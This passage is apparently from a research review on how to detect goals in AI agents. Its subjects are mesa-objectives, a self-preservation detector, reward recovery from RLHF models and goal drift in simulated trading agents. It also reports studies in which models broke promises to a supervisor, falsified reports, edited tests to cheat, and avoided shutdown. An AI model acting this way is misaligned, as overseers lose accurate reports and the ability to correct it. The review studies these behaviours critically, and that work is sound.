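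Another of their examples shows how an intervention can change more than intended. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive. When the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it, the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, naming it may have changed how the model weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. A better test would include the explosive's name in both prompts and vary only whether the user says they already know how to make it.

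### The objective inside the system

An agent that passes all these tests for months may have the goal inside it, or may only behave as if it did. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates these possibilities. A system's behavioural objective is the one its behaviour appears to optimise, or what perfect IRL would recover. Its mesa-objective is the one it actually uses when it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well. Anything has a behavioural objective (a bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap), but only a system that carries out such a search has a mesa-objective.

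"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a system's behavioural objective as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover. This definition needs a correction, because even perfect IRL returns a set of reward functions, so a behavioural objective is also a set. A mesa-objective, the objective the system uses internally to choose between plans, could still be a single objective, since the system has to use some particular way of scoring its plans.

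The two can differ after training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Both goals produce the same behaviour until someone puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. An observer who saw the agent only in training could not tell which goal it had, however long it pursued red doors.

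Passing behavioural tests is stronger evidence of an internal goal when the tests are new to the agent. Suppose the key can be in four places, the exit can be locked or unlocked, and the food can be good or bad. That makes 16 situations. An agent that had memorised the right route for each could pass every test limited to those situations without searching for anything. Memorisation becomes a less plausible explanation as the agent succeeds in more new situations, particularly if it does so on the first attempt.

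Failing a test doesn't rule out an internal goal either, because the agent may not have noticed what the observer changed. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

A persistent goal requires something in the system that keeps the goal in force when outside prompts disappear, though it doesn't have to take the form of a search. Suppose an agent writes "get the key" in a file and reads it every morning. The agent keeps the goal if the file is part of the agent; otherwise, the agent is obeying a repeated instruction. Abel and colleagues would say that which description applies depends on where the observer chooses to draw the agent's boundary.

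### A proposed detector of self-preservation

Survival is an especially difficult case because it is useful for almost any task. An agent may avoid shutdown because it wants to survive for its own sake or because it wants to finish its work. The Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol (UCIP), proposed in 2026, tries to distinguish these motives and includes a score for persistence.

Its main experiment used a 10-by-10 grid with a goal cell and a trap that shuts the agent down. One class of agents maximised the number of steps they stayed alive, while a second maximised a task reward and survived only as a means to it. Each class had 30 trajectories of 100 steps. Seven numbers described each step: the two coordinates, the action, the reward, a safety signal, the distance to the goal and whether the agent was alive. The protocol encoded these with a model that had eight hidden units, split the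 units into two groups of four, and computed what the paper calls the entanglement entropy of one group.

The entropy was higher for the agents that valued survival for its own sake, by 0.381 on average, and UCIP classified every class of agent correctly. But the size of the gap varied widely between tests:

| Test | Gap |
|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.381 |
| Rerun with nominally the same settings | 0.577 |
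| Comparison of model sizes, eight hidden units, shorter training | 0.038 |
| Comparison of grid sizes, 10-by-10 grid | 0.863 |
| Comparison of grid sizes, 50-by-50 grid | 0.0025 |
| A one-dimensional corridor, without retraining | −0.035 |

The protocol also wrongly flagged 40% of agents in a control group with highly random behaviour and 40% to 75% of agents that imitated self-preservation, exceeding its own limit of 25% for each group.

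The results don't support the claim by UCIP's developer that only the quantum-style model could separate the two classes. The classical version scored 0.000 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. It ranked every pair of agents in the wrong order, so it separated the classes perfectly and only needed the sign of its output reversed. The comparison also used entropy for the quantum-style model but average activation for the classical one.

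The "entanglement" can't be entanglement. Two groups of units are entangled if no mixture of separate states for each group can reproduce their joint state. For an input v, the protocol uses the thermal state

ρ(v) = exp(−βH(v)) / Z(v),

where H(v), the Hamiltonian, gives the energy and Z(v) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The printed Hamiltonian is a sum of terms that each involve one hidden unit, H = H₁ + … + H₈. Terms for different units don't affect each other, so the exponential splits into a product:

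ρ(v) = ρ₁(v) ⊗ ρ₂(v) ⊗ … ⊗ ρ₈(v).

The symbol ⊗ joins the states of independent units, so for a given input the two groups are neither correlated nor entangled. Averaging over many inputs could create correlations, but the result would still be a mixture of separate states. The entropy of the first group is just the sum S(ρ₁) + S(ρ₂) + S(ρ₃) + S(ρ₄), which measures how random each unit is by itself.

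This randomness depends on how strongly the input drives the unit. If the input applies a field h to a unit and the model adds a fixed sideways field Γ, the unit's two states have probabilities p and 1 − p, with

p = (1 + tanh(β√(h² + Γ²))) / 2.

UCIP sets β to 1 and Γ to 0.5. A unit with no input field then has an entropy of 0.58, and a field of 1 reduces this to 0.32. Four units can have at most 2.33 in total. The average entropies in the corridor test were 2.22 to 2.26, close to this maximum, which suggests the input was barely driving the units. A higher score for agents that value survival means only that their trajectories drive the four units less strongly.

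The model takes its name from *Quantum Boltzmann Machine* (Amin, Andriyash and colleagues, 2016), which proposed a learning model based on the thermal state of a quantum system whose units, unlike those here, can influence each other. Such units can be entangled, but the entropy of one group would still not measure entanglement alone, because it would also include ordinary thermal randomness.

The persistence score compares the model's main patterns in successive stretches of a trajectory. It was 0.195 higher for the agents that valued survival for its own sake when the stretches were 40 steps long, but 0.117 lower when they were 10 steps long. Because the patterns come from the recorded steps, the score doesn't distinguish a lasting goal from an unchanging environment. An agent that found a safe corner and stayed there should score highly because its surroundings never changed.

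UCIP's main problem, which a better measure of entropy would not fix, is that it analyses trajectories rather than the agent's internal workings. It therefore can't distinguish two agents that behave identically in the same environment unless the recorded rewards differ, in which case the observer already has part of the answer. Ward and colleagues' definition suggests a more direct test, which is to guarantee that the task will be completed even if the agent is shut down. An agent that knows this and wants only to complete the task no longer has a reason to avoid the trap, but one that wants to survive still does.

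## What has been found in trained neural networks

Trained neural networks are in some ways easier to study than mice, because researchers often know which reward trained a network, and they can rerun it, edit its instructions and inspect its internal activity. But the training reward isn't necessarily the network's goal, as Hubinger and colleagues' example of the red doors showed. A method that recovers the training reward has therefore passed a useful test, but may not have found the network's goal.

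### Recovering a reward from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often tune it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model that predicts people's judgments scores the outputs, and the language model learns to write outputs that score well. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied IRL to models tuned this way. They defined a state as the prompt plus the text so far and an action as the next token, so the next state is the old state with that token added.

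In this setup, the text only grows, so the model never returns to an earlier state, and potential shaping can move reward freely between tokens. With no discounting, a model that loses a point for an insult behaves exactly like one that loses a point for the preceding word and regains it if the next word is not an insult. Behaviour can at most determine the difference in total reward between two complete outputs for the same prompt.

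For a fully trained model, that difference has a simple formula. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The optimal policy is then

π(o | p) = π₀(o | p) exp(R(o) / β) / Z(p),

where p is the prompt, o is the output, π₀ is the original model and Z(p) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(o) = β log(π(o | p) / π₀(o | p)) + β log Z(p).

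The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt. If tuning made one reply 20 times as probable and another half as probable, the first reply's reward must be higher than the second's by β log 40, or about 3.7β. Real training stops short of the optimum, so this would only be approximate.

Joselowitz and colleagues instead fitted a scoring function to examples:

1. Use a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and tune two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less abusive text.
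2. Pair non-toxic outputs from the tuned model with toxic outputs from the original one.
3. Train a linear layer, which reads the original model's internal representation of a text, to give the non-toxic output in each pair the higher score. Pairs in the wrong order count double.

On 500 comments, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards classified 84% correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, slightly more than the true reward did. A perfect copy of the true reward would have scored lower, so this accuracy shows that the recovered rewards detect toxicity but doesn't measure how closely they match the reward that trained the models.

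The chosen pairs also already contained much of the answer, because a scoring function trained to separate toxic from non-toxic text will learn about toxicity even if the tuned model was pursuing something else. The larger model's results are some reason to suspect this happened. Tuning reduced its chance of producing toxic text only from 23.7% to 22.2%, compared with a fall from 12.4% to 6.7% for the smaller model, yet its recovered reward was more accurate. But when the researchers started from a badly tuned version of the smaller model, accuracy fell to 50%, so the quality of the tuned outputs clearly mattered.

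Joselowitz and colleagues found non-identifiability when they compared the reward functions from 60 successive rounds of training. Eight of them classified toxicity about equally well, but some gave toxic text large penalties while others gave non-toxic text large rewards. The researchers regard this as a strength, because each function might reflect a different human preference. That seems doubtful, since all 60 came from one training run on the same data. Some of the differences may also be superficial, because adding a constant to the reward for every output can turn large rewards for non-toxic text into large penalties for toxic text without changing any incentive.

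Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, used a simpler setup. The prompt is the state and the whole reply is a single action, so shaping cannot move reward between tokens. They collected 20,000 pairs of replies, one from the original model and one from the tuned model, and treated the tuned model's reply as the preferred one. They trained a second scoring function, added to the first, only on "failures", which are pairs that the current scoring function ranks wrongly or almost equally. The second function has to separate these pairs by a wider margin.

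The table gives the results for the maximum entropy versions on a model with 410 million parameters. The distance between the recovered and true rewards, calculated after removing differences in units, runs from 0 for the same incentives to 2 for opposite ones. F1 is a measure of classification accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
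| Extra weight on failures, found using toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures, found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The best classifier was the furthest from the true reward. The paper's text says the version without labels had the smallest distance, but its table shows the opposite. The method that came closest used labels marking which texts were toxic, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal would not have.

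Patel and colleagues also prove that stricter margins shrink the feasible reward set, and conclude that this reduces non-identifiability. But for the linear rewards in the proof, stricter margins only exclude rewards that are too small in scale. Any reward that satisfies the ordinary margins will satisfy stricter ones if we multiply it by a large enough number, and multiplying it doesn't change which outputs get higher rewards. The stricter margins therefore don't rule out any rival set of incentives.

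To test the recovered rewards, they used them to train a model again. Toxicity fell to about 6% with the failure-aware reward and 9% with the standard one, compared with 4% with the true reward. The recovered rewards are therefore useful for reducing toxicity, but as in Shah and colleagues' grids, a reward can produce good behaviour in the tested environment while being wrong about much else.

### Goals in a prompt

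In both of these studies, each task ended after a single output. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would stick to a goal over a long task. Four language models managed a simulated stock portfolio. A system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's input, gave them a goal such as minimising the emissions of the companies they invested in. News articles and emails then put pressure on them to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, without directly instructing them to change.

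The researchers measured drift against a baseline run without this pressure:

drift = share of budget invested according to the goal in the baseline − the same share under pressure,

with negative values counted as zero. If a model invests 80% of its budget according to its goal in the baseline but only 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Averaged over 20 runs, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the models more forcefully to ignore the competing goal greatly reduced drift in both cases.

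In a harder test, the models first had to pursue profit so that they could later reduce emissions, and were supposed to switch once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made purchases that counted as drift. It sometimes failed to sell all of its old high-emission stocks, but this drift was minimal even after 64 steps, or over 90,000 tokens.

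Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one repeated token, keeping the input the same length, the models drifted much less in most cases. When they replaced the model's own earlier responses with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such responses. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of earlier responses, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. It also shows that a high drift score doesn't require a new goal, because a model that copied the meaningless text and stopped trading would get the maximum score.

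Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models or model variants from 2025 in a similar trading simulation, with GPT-4o mini for comparison. When the goal was profit, all the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the original goal.

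Some of the other models identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. For example, after a long phase of low-emission investing, they put new money into profitable stocks but kept the stocks they already held. The drift score does not distinguish this from a partial change of goal. In a simulated emergency room, where models ranked patients in a queue, most newer models recovered much better after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task may have made the goal's requirements clearer.

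The goal in these experiments may be an instruction that stays in the model's context rather than something the model keeps. The model's weights don't change during a run, so anything it retains from one step to the next must be in the text it receives, which includes the system prompt every time. We would expect thirty steps of steady investing from a model that rereads its instructions and obeys them at each step. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals from prompts, not goals acquired in training.

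After 15 steps in which the agent pursued profit, Menon and colleagues edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions and left the rest of the transcript in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched.

The models that switched were following the current instruction. The others kept pursuing profit after the instruction to do so was gone. They may have had a persistent goal, or they may have been continuing the pattern of their own profit-seeking decisions, 15 steps of which were still in their context. Deleting those steps too would leave nothing from the first phase, so any remaining preference for profit would have to come from training or from something else in the new prompt.

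### Goals that outlast a stage of training

A trained network's weights can preserve a goal after the goal's original source has disappeared. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They first trained twelve agents to reach one object each, then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object, which produced 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

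They tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that the agents had never seen. They then gave each object a score and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

This is a Boltzmann-rational choice between two rewards. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. These agents had never faced a choice between two rewarded objects during training, so they could have behaved much less consistently.

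Agents continued to value features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object did not share them. No instruction or transcript carried this preference over, so it must have persisted in the weights. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

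This is better evidence of persistence than steady behaviour under a fixed prompt, but it doesn't show that the agents wanted the objects. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. A network that had learned to move towards certain shapes on sight would produce similar scores, and moving the objects would not reveal this.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

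A language model that does what its developers want is hard to distinguish from one that does whatever earns reward, because developers try to reward what they want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs about what different parties prefer. They trained copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For example, one copy learned that the automated grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and another learned the reverse.

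The researchers had to change the preferences of both graders and users, because in early experiments that described only one party, models inferred that the others would agree with it. For example, a model that learned only that graders like double quotation marks might use them to please users. The researchers also avoided putting the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want.

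Their measure compares how often the two copies show a feature f, such as double quotation marks:

gap = logit R(grader prefers f, other party opposes it) − logit R(grader opposes f, other party prefers it),

where R is the rate and logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model's behaviour follows the grader more than the other party. To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the right party. The version trained to please users was an exception, since it slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks, although it favoured users more than the original model did.

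They then studied four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training progressed, even when these conflicted with European law or with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

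In an experiment on honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to complete a task. One of two copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
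|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards completion. That would make sense if it already assumed the grader rewards completion. In some transcripts, it reasoned about how the grader would score it before deciding to break the promise. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

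A false belief and a desire can still be hard to tell apart, as with the agent looking for a missing key. A larger gap could mean that the late model cares more about the grader, or that it absorbed the documents more thoroughly. Behaviour changed little in conflicts without a grader, which is evidence against later models being better at learning from documents in general. They may still have learned more readily about graders in particular, since their training had given them more experience of being graded. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations, including longer reasoning, and found none that accounted for the increase. Their evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run.

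They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. In one set of short tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the models' methods of cheating, so the results suggest that the training made the models more sensitive to graders in general.

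None of this shows whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake. It might, for example, please the grader to avoid being modified, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both motives as reward-seeking. It could help to distinguish them if the model were taught that the grader will record a score but nobody will ever use it. A model that pleases the grader only to avoid modification would then have no reason to continue, while one that values a high score for its own sake would still have a reason.

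### Reading a goal from a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. In the grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map, predicting what was in each cell from the model's activity and the cell's coordinates. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with only 39.1% for a linear probe. The more accurate probe usually identified the goal square but often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too.

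As the first section described, over half of the model's wrong moves were right on the decoded map, so an inaccurate map could explain them, but an unrelated map would also make some wrong moves look right. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards any given square, so nearly half of all moves would look right for a goal in a random place. On the most open grids where the model made mistakes, 88% of its wrong moves were right on the decoded map, compared with only 37% in mazes. A faulty map is therefore a much more convincing explanation for the mistakes on open grids than for those in mazes.

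Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the true grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. If the decoded map accurately showed what guided the model, we would expect the reverse. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to forcing the probe to choose a single location each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely locations, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did, but allowing more locations also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

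They also trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had finished reasoning, up from 41.5% before. At best, probes predicted five moves in a row 7.3% of the time, well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing but too low to recover most plans. The map was harder to decode after reasoning, which may mean that the model had shifted from representing the layout to representing its immediate choice.

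Even a perfect map decoded from the model would not show which square the model is trying to reach. The probe finds the square that the prompt calls the goal, but a model told to avoid that square would also need to represent its location. To find out whether the representation guides the model's choices, researchers have to change it and see whether the model moves somewhere else. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's choices only by editing all of its layers at once, either where it read the grid or just before it answered. Editing one layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect.

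A probe can also predict an agent's goal from information about its situation, even if the network doesn't represent that goal. Researchers trained a network with about 5 million parameters to play Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Linear probes on the network's activity accurately predicted which of several candidate goals the agent would pursue next. But probes given only the game's current state did just as well, because an agent's surroundings and possessions often make its next task obvious. The researchers also tried to use the probes' results to steer the network towards other goals, but this failed. Without the comparison to game-state probes, they could easily have mistaken the original probes' accuracy for evidence that the network represented its goals.

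The researchers had more success with the weights. They trained copies of the network on narrower rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transferred a small part of the changed weights back to the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new reward. A small change can therefore redirect the agent, but the extra training may have created the new tendency instead of revealing an existing goal. The researchers interpreted the agent as having separate reflexes for particular goals, rather than a general planner whose goal they could replace.

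### Plans in a Sokoban network

Researchers have found much clearer internal plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the network and then edited its activity to change the probes' predictions. The table compares how well each probe predicted its target (F1, out of 100) with how often an edit changed the network's action as intended.

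| What the probe reads | Prediction score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best of several alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

We would naturally call the next box and the next target the network's subgoals. Probes could read both to some extent, but editing them had little effect. The probes may have picked up by-products of a plan that the network stores as directions. If so, "put this box on that target" could describe the behaviour well even though the network uses no such subgoal to choose its moves.

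Internal evidence also explained some behaviour that seemed pointless. The network often walks in circles before pushing a box, although every step reduces its reward. An IRL method would have to treat these moves as mistakes or assign them a spurious subgoal. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plan changed 60% faster during the circles than at other times. Giving the network several extra steps to process the opening position before moving raised its success rate by 4.7%. The circles apparently give the network more time to plan.

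Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found the plan without using probes. Each layer of the network contains grids of activity called channels, which have the same shape as the puzzle. In some of these, called path channels, strong activity at a square means that a box there will later move in a particular direction. Preventing 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next reduced the success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for the same number of randomly chosen path channels.

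They could also follow much of the planning process in the weights:

1. Activity begins next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, usually in a straight line unless something is in the way.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and removes its last few steps.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

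Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had been trained only on 10-by-10 levels. The researchers found similar channels and weights in four other networks they had trained separately. This is more direct evidence that an agent plans than most behavioural studies can offer.

It is less clear whether the network has a mesa-objective, which would require it to compare plans by some internal score. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the best. In a later talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues called the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. They pointed to the competition between directions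 as "sort of a value function". The competition selects between partial plans, but stronger activity need not represent higher expected reward. The network's preference for covering targets seems to lie partly in the weights that start and stop paths at targets, rather than in a separate goal that a researcher could read or replace.

The path channels also don't show whether the network places each box for its own sake or as a means of finishing the level. Training rewarded both, with 1 point for each box and 10 for finishing the level. On some levels, the network pushes the first box onto a target too early and blocks the rest. It might value the immediate point too highly, or it might not have planned far enough ahead. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network six extra steps of processing before its first move, it avoided this mistake. The extra steps didn't change its weights or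 any preference stored in them, so insufficient planning is the better explanation.
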